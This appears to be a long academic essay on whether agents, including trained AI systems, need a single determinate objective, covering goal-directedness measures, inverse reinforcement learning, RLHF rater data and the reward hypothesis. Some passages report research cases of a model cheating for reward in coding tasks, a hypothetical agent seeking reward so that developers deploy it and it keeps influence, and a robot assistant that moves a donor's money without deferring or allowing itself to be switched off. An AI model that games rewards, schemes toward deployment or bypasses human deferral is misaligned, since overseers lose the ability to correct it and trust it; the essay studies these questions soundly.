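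Suppose a writer has a year to finish a book, and a good enough book takes between 200 and 240 days of work. The writer can take 125 days off without putting the book at risk. After 165 days off, the book will definitely not be good enough. No rule determines which days the writer must work, and on almost any morning a day off would do no harm. The requirement to work enough days applies to the year as a whole, much as the case against the double switch applied to the pair of switches. But it can also guide the writer on a particular morning, because someone who has already taken 160 days off has strong reason to work today.

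Chrisoula Andreou's *Incommensurable Alternatives and Rational Choice* (2005) goes further, arguing that people can and should have complete preferences even over the incommensurable alternatives they face. On this view, Raz's chooser can accept that neither career is better and still form a preference for one, somewhat as Chang's chooser commits to one. Such a preference would protect the donor from the double switch. It would also protect a forgetful donor, who can't follow Thornley's policy because it requires knowing which options one has passed up.

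A donor with a good memory needs only to rule out plans that are definitely worse than another available plan, and later to refuse anything worse than what they gave up. They don't have to decide what art is worth, and can leave the weight open for projects that nobody has yet proposed. The writer also needs a record, because an unfinished manuscript, unlike the self-torturer's dial, may not show how many of the spare days have gone. A writer who decides each morning without counting can use them all up.

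## Must an agent have one determinate objective to count as pursuing a goal?

A donor who never decides exactly what art is worth can still avoid wasting money for years, but someone might doubt that this donor is pursuing a goal at all. On this view, an agent pursues a goal only if some precise objective is the agent's own. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 defines a different objective, and none of them is the donor's. Tenenbaum would disagree, because he regards indeterminate ends as the normal case, but the doubt has a serious argument behind it.

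### Why a loose goal can seem to explain nothing

People attribute goals to explain and predict behaviour. If a mouse wants cheese, we expect it to end up where the cheese is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used this idea to define a numerical measure. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

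In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves left or right. Guessing at random gives each move a probability of a half, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictions based on the hypothesis that it seeks cheese have an average log probability of −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible.

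When nobody knows which function a system is optimising, MacDermott and colleagues take a set of candidates and use the best score any of them achieves. Adding candidates can never lower this score. If the set is rich enough and includes functions of the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what it does. Attributing a loose enough set of objectives to an agent therefore explains nothing, because the set fits any behaviour. If we instead attribute a single objective, the agent's next choice may prove us wrong.

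However, requiring one precise objective doesn't prevent empty explanations. A function that rewards exactly what a system does is a precise objective, and so is total indifference, which fits any behaviour. To prevent such explanations, an observer has to limit which objectives may be used. MacDermott and colleagues suggest considering only functions of certain variables, such as where the mouse ends up, or penalising complicated functions. Both limits work for sets of objectives as well as for single ones.

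Observers can also attribute too precise a goal. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that cross a small grid to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the best policies scored lower for goal-directedness towards it, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the same policies still scored highly when the researchers let the utility function vary, because the agents headed for the nearest part of the region, just as they would if they were aiming at that part alone. An observer who trusted the higher score would credit them with a narrower goal than they were built to pursue.

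### How much a set of objectives rules out

The donor's goal is neither precise nor empty. Take projects A, A+, B and C, and the earlier project that scored 6 on art and 3 on relief, here called F. These five projects make ten pairs. The table shows how many of the pairs have a definite winner. (In the last row, C counts as better than F, because F catches up only if art has all the weight.)

| Admissible weights on art | Pairs ranked, out of 10 |
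|---|---|
| 0.55 only | 10 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 9 |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 5 |
| 0 to 1 | 4 |

One measure of how much a goal guides action is the share of pairs of options in which it ranks one strictly above the other. Ties are excluded because otherwise total indifference would score 100 per cent. The share depends on which options are available. The donor's range ranks five of the ten pairs, and four of those five include F, so removing F lowers the share from a half to one in six. The measure also doesn't capture some guidance, such as the fact that C is never the best choice.

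For a single choice, it may be better to count the options that are best at no admissible weight. Here those are A, C and F, which leaves A+ and B. This count can exclude options even when the set of objectives ranks no pairs. For example, a set containing only one objective and its exact reverse ranks no pairs, but an option in the middle of the ranking is best on neither. Guidance disappears when every available option is the single best on some objective in the set. The goal then explains nothing, because no choice from the menu could count against it. Otherwise, it explains some contrasts and not others. The donor's goal can explain why the money went to B rather than C, but not why it went to B rather than A+.

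Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make a similar distinction for AI systems. A system is weakly predictable in a new situation if we can use its past behaviour to rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be an important guarantee when the decisions ruled out are the unsafe ones.

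Another measure of goal-directedness doesn't start from a single objective. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera measure a policy's goal-directedness by comparing how likely it is to result from two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. One of their methods picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They reason that goal-directed policies should do well on many reward functions because they adapt to new circumstances. On this approach, we can have good evidence that a system is goal-directed without good evidence for any particular goal.

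An agent therefore doesn't seem to need one determinate objective to count as pursuing a goal. The goal has to rule out some of the things the agent could have done, but it can leave more than one open.

### Aims as the best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretivism, also known as interpretationism, gives a reason to doubt that every agent has a single true underlying objective. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that even very simple creatures could meet this condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates the view with Dennett and Donald Davidson, and discusses it in connection with language agents, which are programs that use a language model and store their observations and plans as text.

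One such agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That description doesn't determine whether a large party without music is better than a small one with it. If the agent invites guests and chooses a date, an interpretivist can still credit it with the goal, because the goal makes sense of what it does.

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson use interpretivism to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief can be indeterminate. They suppose that a person's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that make the best sense of the person's dispositions. If several probability functions tie for best, the person's degree of confidence is indeterminate. The same reasoning applies to utilities. If each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 makes equally good sense of everything the donor is disposed to do, the donor's weight is indeterminate. On this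 view, having a weight is just acting in ways that the weight best explains, so there is no hidden fact for the donor to discover.

A critic might answer that the donor must eventually fund something. If the donor would always choose B over A, only weights up to 4/7 fit that choice, and enough choices like this would narrow the range to almost nothing. A and B stay tied only if the donor's dispositions are unsettled, so that the donor might choose either. Williams describes how one could test for this by offering someone a choice, erasing their memory of it, and repeating the offer many times, sometimes with a different prize.

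Mixed results alone wouldn't prove much, because an agent with a precise goal may make mistakes. Also offering a choice between A and A+ helps distinguish such an agent from one with a gap. At a weight of 0.55, B is 0.15 points better than A, and A+ is 0.2 points better than A. If an agent with that weight makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the size of the difference, it would choose A over A+ almost as often as A over B. An agent with a gap would waver between A and B but always prefer A+ to A.

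Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories, seems a poor way for the critic to break ties here. The simplest weight in the donor's range is probably 0.5, and it would be strange to conclude from its simplicity that the donor values art and relief equally.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that several interpretations of a system's goal can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context. A mouse, for example, could be said to want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

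But we can answer many of their questions by swapping the cheese for another piece, or feeding the mouse first, and watching what it does. An experiment can often show which of two descriptions fits better if they predict different behaviour. If their predictions never differ, the choice between them makes no difference to what the mouse will do.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence that the networks lacked determinate goals, since running them on both tasks could have shown which one each had learned.

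### Many rewards for one policy

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on a policy, meaning a rule for acting in each situation. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward function that might explain it. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and always goes left. Here are four of the reward functions that fit:

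| Reward for left | Reward for right | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 0 | left |
| 1 | 0.99 | left |
| 3 | 3 | either |

Any pair of rewards fits the agent's behaviour as long as the reward for left is at least as high. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and proposes choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This method favours the second row of the table over the third, but nothing the agent has done supports that preference.

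Extra assumptions can rule out some of the rewards. If an indifferent agent would sometimes go right, the constant reward in the last row no longer fits the behaviour. The agent's mistakes can also provide evidence about its rewards. On a common model, the chance of going left increases with the difference in reward. At one level of noise, the agent goes left 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when it is 2. An observer who knew the noise level could work out the difference from these frequencies, but not the rewards themselves, because rewards of 101 and 100 would produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 0.

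### Which differences matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour unchanged. They point out that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidate reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For instance, multiplying every reward by 5 never changes which policy is optimal.

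Another harmless change is potential shaping, which gives an agent extra reward for progress and takes it back later. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for leaving a building. Now give it 4 more points whenever it reaches the front door, and deduct 4 whenever it moves on from there, in either direction. Every route out still earns 10 points in total, so the best route is the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, on a standard model in which an expert's choices are somewhat random, the expert's behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also can't reveal changes to the reward in situations that the policy never reaches.

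The zero point of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale is a free choice, but a constant added to the reward at every step has a larger total effect in longer tasks. If the robot loses 1 point for every step it spends in the building, it should leave quickly. If we add 2 to each of these rewards, it gains 1 point per step and should stay. More generally, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that when tasks can end early, reward functions that differ only by a constant can have different optimal policies.

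Two reward functions can favor the same choice in one environment and different choices in another. Suppose that going left takes the agent to a red room or a blue room, with equal chances, and that going right earns nothing. One reward function gives 1 point for either room. Another gives 10 points for the red room and −8 for the blue one. Going left earns 1 point on average under both, so we can't tell them apart by watching the agent here. Then someone locks the red room, and going left always leads to the blue one. Going left is still the better choice under the first function, but going right is now better under the second.

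Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is severe. They consider a learning method that is sensitive only to such averages, and a new environment that behaves differently from the old one in some places. Whatever values one picks for the actions in those places, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof assumes that reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action. It also shows only that such a function exists, and a method that favours simple functions might never choose it.

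Varied observations reduce the ambiguity. If the agent still goes left when three-quarters of the journeys end in the blue room, the function with −8 no longer fits, because going left would then earn −3.5 on average. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to new ones, even if it isn't fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery of the reward with the weaker aim of finding one that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour, which is usually enough to predict what an agent will do.

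### Unknown, equivalent or unsettled?

Many reward functions can fit an agent's choices even when its goal is determinate. Suppose a program ranks the donor's projects with a weight of 0.55, and we see only its choices. We may not know its objective, but it is definite, and we could find it by reading the code. Doubling all the program's scores would give another description of the same objective. The donor's own objective is indeterminate because the candidate weights lead to different choices in some cases, and no fact about the donor makes one of them the correct weight.

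A trained policy is closer to the program than to the donor. After training, a neural network's fixed parameters determine a probability for each action in every situation, including untested ones. If the network has learned to reach yellow cheese, we may not know whether it is after cheese or yellow things. A test with white cheese and a yellow brick might show that it always goes to the brick, in which case its aim was unknown rather than indeterminate.

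*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, mentions a model that cheated to gain reward when writing code but behaved as intended in chat. One could describe the model as having two goals, one goal that depends on the context, or no general goal. Even if everything the model would do is fixed, there may be no best answer to what it is trying to do.

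An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends treatments to get the best average outcome. It must then choose between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments for these patients. From those data, the researchers calculate that the system might expect the second treatment to do anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first, on a scale from −1 to 1, so nobody can predict its choice even though its goal is known.

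A language model's goals and beliefs are often both in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives are easy to guess. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system that keeps missing a target may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. It is also unclear which thing has the goal. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not with the model itself. If so, one network may support many agents, and whether each has a determinate objective is a separate question.

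### An exact loss and the process around it

*The behavioral selection model* also examines a simplified coding agent whose training reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. The agent could earn the highest possible reward with any of several motives. It might want reward itself. It might want something in the distant future, such as more paperclips, and seek reward so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have several narrow drives that together produce the same behaviour.

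These are distinct objectives, because they can lead an agent to act differently. The post describes a case in which developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train away the tendency. An agent that wants to keep its influence after deployment would refuse. So there is often a fact about which objective a given network has, even if nobody knows it yet, though the objective may change. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, predicts that AI systems' motives will change during deployment, especially if they gain better memory and keep learning.

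The training process, by contrast, has an exact written loss, which ranks any two networks by how well they do on the training data. Two networks that behave identically on those data but differently everywhere else have the same loss. They are tied rather than unranked, because the slightest improvement on the training data would put one ahead, however badly it behaved elsewhere.

But the network that training produces also depends on the initial parameters, the examples and their order, and when the developers stop, so it isn't necessarily the one with the lowest loss. *The behavioral selection model* observes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Developers also test a model before releasing it and may retrain it if they dislike what they find.

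"Minimise this loss" therefore describes the formula exactly but only roughly describes what the process tends to produce. One could equally describe the process as lowering the loss while staying close to the starting network, or as lowering the loss until the model passes the developers' tests. These descriptions imply different results from further training, and neither may fit the process better until the developers decide how to continue. In that sense, the objective can be unsettled even though every number in the loss is exact. Two runs with the same loss can produce networks that behave alike in training but differently in use, and the formula does not determine which network the developers wanted.

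## What happens to a vague target when a system is trained on it?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot meant to be helpful and harmless, whose user says they feel tired and can't concentrate. The chatbot could accurately describe the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor, or reassure them. The best reply depends on how one ranks accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance, and the aim of being "helpful and harmless" doesn't settle that ranking.

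After training, though, the chatbot has a definite probability of giving each reply. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers write some guidance and raters compare pairs of replies. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score replies, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score highly. Each step makes the target more precise, often in a way that nobody consciously chose.

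### What written principles settle

A very general principle leaves much open to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against written principles. The researchers behind the method tried the principle of doing what is good for humanity. They warned that this leaves the interpretation to the AI system, whose reading presumably depends in some complex way on the text it first learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests adding human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many contexts and cultures, much as court rulings add detail to a statute.

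Longer documents settle more questions, and in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for what such documents still leave open. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent on IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

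Different companies may want different behaviour, so these figures alone don't show that any document is vague. A more telling test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies read the specification and judged by majority whether each answer complied, counting ambiguous compliance as a failure. All five models' answers failed on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1 per cent of requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another. When five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would break a safety principle and refusing would break the principle of assuming the user's best intentions.

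Such a contradiction differs from vagueness because no precise version fits all the rules, whereas a vague rule has several admissible precise versions. The researchers also found cases where very different answers all complied with the specification. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The specification did not rank these answers.

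The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification's requirement of factual accuracy can be read either way.

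Judges can also disagree because one of them is careless. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found both kinds of disagreement when models labelled harmful conversations using the same detailed document. Three frontier models disagreed 191 times. The researchers checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. Each model cited a real provision, and a human had to decide how suspicious to be of the user before choosing between their answers. A smaller model's disagreements with one of the frontier models looked more like mistakes. In 93 per cent of them, the smaller model had flagged too much, for example by reacting to a harmful keyword and ignoring the exclusions that followed.

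Adding detail to a vague rule can remove much of its ambiguity. In an experiment described in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a model audited 37,286 moderation cases from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit three times, with only the rule text changing. With just the titles of the rules, the measured ambiguity was 18.2 per cent. Adding descriptions reduced it to 8.8 per cent, and adding examples and exceptions reduced it to 7.4 per cent. For posts that moderators had removed, descriptions reduced ambiguity from 32.0 to 10.2 per cent, and examples and exceptions brought no further improvement. The people who write the added text decide which ways of making the rules precise it excludes.

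### Who compares the replies

Someone then has to apply the guidance to actual replies. Anthropic says that for one early dataset it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counted as helpful or harmful (quoted by Buyl and colleagues). OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. In Anthropic's account of Constitutional AI, a model compared replies using one principle at a time. If accuracy and reassurance favour different replies, the model's choice could therefore depend on which principle it was given.

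Buyl and colleagues measured how much raters had to decide for themselves. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and two public datasets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, if either. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a reply, and no principle favours the other.
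- *Conflict*: some principles favour one reply and some the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either reply.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. No principle always took priority, so the raters had no simple ranking. Where the principles agreed on the better reply, the raters still chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the other dataset. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those they enforce.

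That conclusion is plausible, but these figures may exaggerate the difference. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, which the researchers applied afterwards. A rater who rejected the "consensus" may only have disagreed with GPT-4o about what a principle meant. GPT-4o itself went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, which is to be expected because it had helped to define it.

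These categories don't identify incommensurable replies either. As Wang points out, one reply may be clearly better overall even when principles conflict. The study also counts any rater who prefers neither reply as indifferent, so it can't distinguish a tie from a preferential gap, even when a rater can answer "neither".

### One number for every reply

Most preference datasets don't include a "neither" option, and raters have to pick a winner. The usual way to turn their picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) is the score of reply A, the probability that a rater picks A over B is

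P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent, and it rises as A's score increases relative to B's. Developers adjust the reward model so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose one rater finds two replies, A and B, exactly equal, and another finds them incommensurable. Both have to choose, so both choose at random, and over 100 comparisons each picks A about 50 times. Any sequence of picks is equally likely from either rater, so no one could tell from the record which rater produced it. The reward model gives A and B equal scores in both cases, as it would for a crowd in which half the raters firmly preferred A and half firmly preferred B. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) separates a person's own indecision from disagreement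 between people, but developers can't separate the two if they keep only the total number of picks.

A small improvement to A would distinguish the first two raters. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A that both raters always pick over A. The table shows how often each rater would make each choice. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry model's predictions after it is fitted to the second rater's choices, with each pair compared equally often.

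| Choice | A and B equal | A and B incommensurable | Model fitted to the incommensurable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| A+ over B | 100% | 50% | 68% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores rank A+ above B and B above A. The rater made neither of those judgements, and the model now assigns a lower probability to the one judgement the rater did make. Extra data wouldn't help, because no scores can represent a gap. Developers could notice the poor fit only if raters compared the same replies, or very similar ones, many times. Even then, the cause might only be that the rater is unsure which reply is better.

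The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* argues against scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then combining the scores, because the two values share no common measure. It recommends asking raters which reply is better overall for some purpose, such as benefiting humanity. Both methods end up giving each reply a single number, but they differ in who decides how the two values trade off. Developers who use separate scores have to choose a formula for combining them, whereas raters' overall comparisons imply one.

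### When a rational person looks unreliable

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing people to choose can mislead a learner in another way. They consider a fully rational person with two utility functions, who can't compare two options when each scores higher on a different function. If she has to choose anyway, she combines the functions using a weight, drawing a new one each time from a distribution around some average. The learner assumes that she has a single utility function and that she sometimes makes mistakes.

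Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of option *x* over option *y* on the two functions. If *t* is the average weight on the first function and τ is the standard deviation of the weight, then

P(*x* over *y*) ≈ Φ( [*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂] / [τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|] )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. The approximation requires the weight to vary only a little. The formula has the same form as a standard model of an error-prone chooser, except that the amount of "error" depends on the options.

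Suppose the donor who cares about art and homelessness gives art an average weight of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Project A beats B by 3 points on art and loses by 4 on homelessness relief, so the donor picks A about 33 per cent of the time. The donor picks A+ over B about 56 per cent of the time, but always picks A+ over A. Someone who assumes the donor has one fixed weight would think the donor makes mistakes in comparisons with B but never between A and A+.

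Benavoli and colleagues study what a robot assistant would do with this evidence. In their model, the robot can act on its own judgement, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then let it act or switch it off. Suppose the money will go to A unless the robot moves it to B, and the robot is certain that the donor's true weight is 0.55, so it calculates that B is better by 0.15 points. If it defers, the donor will choose A a third of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 points. By its own estimate, the robot does better if it moves the money without asking. In general, they prove that a robot with no uncertainty about the person's utility won't defer to someone who looks error-prone.

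One recommendation is to let people report that they can't compare two options. The robot then learns both utility functions, and if the person is rational, deferring is never definitely worse than the robot's other actions. This doesn't mean deferring is best, because the robot may be unable to rank its actions.

This result gives developers a good reason not to treat every reversal as a mistake. But the result depends on what the learner assumes. A robot that was uncertain about the donor's utility might still defer, and one that allowed for two utility functions could detect that the reversals occur only where art and relief conflict. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish the donor from someone who has a single utility function but can't tell when one option is slightly better. Forcing that person to choose produces real mistakes, and a learner shouldn't interpret those as a gap.

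### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, training changes the chatbot's policy, the rule that gives each reply its probability. The aim is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers choose the strength of the penalty, λ. If training fully succeeds, the odds of giving reply A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/λ).

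Training can turn a chance imbalance in the data into a strong tendency in the chatbot's replies. Suppose a rater who can't rank A and B picks A 55 times out of 100. Someone choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The fitted scores differ by 0.2. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and λ is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A about seven times as often as B. With a smaller λ, it would almost never give B. This result depends on the rater's picks and the developers' choice of λ, but neither the rater nor the developers decided that A was the better reply.

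Priorities can also change between the reward model and the chatbot. Buyl and colleagues worked out how raters and models ranked the 21 principles when they conflicted, then compared rankings by counting the pairs of principles they put in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Reward models that the researchers trained on the human data differed from the human raters on 14 to 21 per cent of pairs. A Llama model differed from the raters on 69 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's data before training with one of these reward models, and on 71 per cent afterwards. A Mistral model went from 39 to 44 per cent. These changes are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the training brought either model closer to the raters.

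However, the researchers measured language models' priorities by asking the models which of two replies was better. Training had rewarded the models for writing replies, so the models' own replies might reflect the raters' priorities better than their choices between replies do.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from reinforcement learning, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference relation over possible histories of what an agent observes and does. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and one further condition, on how the strength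 of a preference between two futures changes when the same event precedes both.

Completeness, the first condition on their list, allows indifference between two options but doesn't allow them to be left unranked. The hypothesis is therefore false of the donor's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that researchers who accept the hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability.

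A reward function can still produce behaviour that suits a goal with gaps. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is to behave in one specified way, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for each correct action and −1 for any other. The donor could write a reward that led an agent to fund B, but that reward would add a ranking that the donor's goal doesn't contain. Rewarding A and B equally would also add one. According to the same paper, many other ways of stating a goal specify preferences incompletely, and people can usually fill in the rest in more than one way.

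### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options, because the usual methods for pursuing several objectives, mainly weighted sums and Pareto optimisation, can't represent them. He calls this the identification problem.

The self-driving car uses a weighted sum. If one path requires sharp braking and another passes closer to a cyclist, the sum either ranks one above the other or ties them exactly, no matter how hard the engineers would have found the comparison. Much of the engineering research is about finding weights that make planners reliable across driving conditions, which is a different question from how to divide risk between road users.

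Pareto optimisation can only rule options out. In the liver study, it eliminated some policies but couldn't show whether the rest were clearly ranked, tied or incommensurable. Wang adds that no later step recovers that distinction.

Wang argues that this matters even when nobody disagrees about values. A group of experts could be certain that no single set of weights is correct and that a particular choice is therefore hard. A system with only one set of weights couldn't match their judgement. But he doesn't think every machine needs to recognise hard choices. Ordinary computer programs have never done so, and a car that handed each hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous.

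The argument is convincing about the two methods, but it doesn't show that no optimiser could do better. For example, Wang's own tentative remedy is to require several reward models to agree.

Wang accepts that his argument may not apply directly to language models. In his view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker rather than weighing objectives of its own. He says the same of models that act as agents. That seems a weak reason to exclude them, because if an agent books the flight, its user goes to Lisbon however the agent produced the decision.

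Wang gives other reasons for thinking current methods don't solve the problem. Constitutional AI settles trade-offs during training, through a reward model that still gives single scores. A model's uncertainty about its next word doesn't help, because an even split between two answers could reflect ignorance, a tie or a gap. People could in principle train a model to predict which choices humans find incommensurable, but he doubts they could collect good enough labels.

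A language model trained on single scores could still learn to recognise a hard choice. The scores rank replies, and one possible reply is "neither city is better for you, and they aren't equally good". A reward model could score that above both "choose Lisbon" and "choose Barcelona", much as a teacher can give one mark to an essay arguing that two novels are incommensurable. A complete ranking of replies therefore doesn't require a complete ranking of the things they discuss. But the model would learn to recognise hard choices only if raters or written guidance favoured that reply in the right cases, and a dataset of forced choices between cities wouldn't teach it to do so.

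### Preferences or roles?

If human preferences have gaps, perhaps developers should train systems on something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the target. It cites studies that found incomplete preferences in people, and gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Preferences also change, and some are morally unacceptable. Knowing only that a person ranks one thing above another also gives little guidance about new cases where the person's reasons would matter.

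Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward model that gives a single score may still work well for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. But for an assistant with a wide range of tasks, they think the target should be the standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

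Wang agrees that choices alone can't reveal a person's values. Someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by deliberating. But he objects that the standards for a role can produce incommensurable options too. A good assistant should be accurate and should also avoid frightening people, and a user who feels tired may get a reply that is either more accurate or less frightening. He also expects preferences to remain important because preference data are plentiful and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

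His objection shows that role standards don't remove hard choices, but the standards could still include advice on handling them. A good doctor who can't say which of two treatments is better will usually explain both and ask the patient, and an assistant could do the same when it has time. Wang is right, though, that asking people to label choices as incommensurable would be difficult. Raters would have to distinguish incommensurability from a tie and from their own uncertainty, which even philosophers find hard.

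*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to values that developers write down as ordinary text. Such text has no structure to support reliable reasoning about new cases, so developers have to keep patching vague principles when they fail. For example, an automated moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind a value and how it relates to others, but describes them as still mostly theoretical.

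Developers also need a way to train on better standards. If raters compare replies by how well they fit the role of a good assistant and must pick a winner each time, the reward model will again turn their random picks into scores.

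## Do trained language models choose as if they had one ranking?

A reward model gives every reply one score, but a chatbot trained on those scores need not have one ranking of cities, careers or moral principles. Researchers have looked for such a ranking by offering language models many pairs of options and checking whether a single ordering accounts for the choices. An interpretivist would count an ordering that did this well enough as the model's own. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

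### Fitting one utility function

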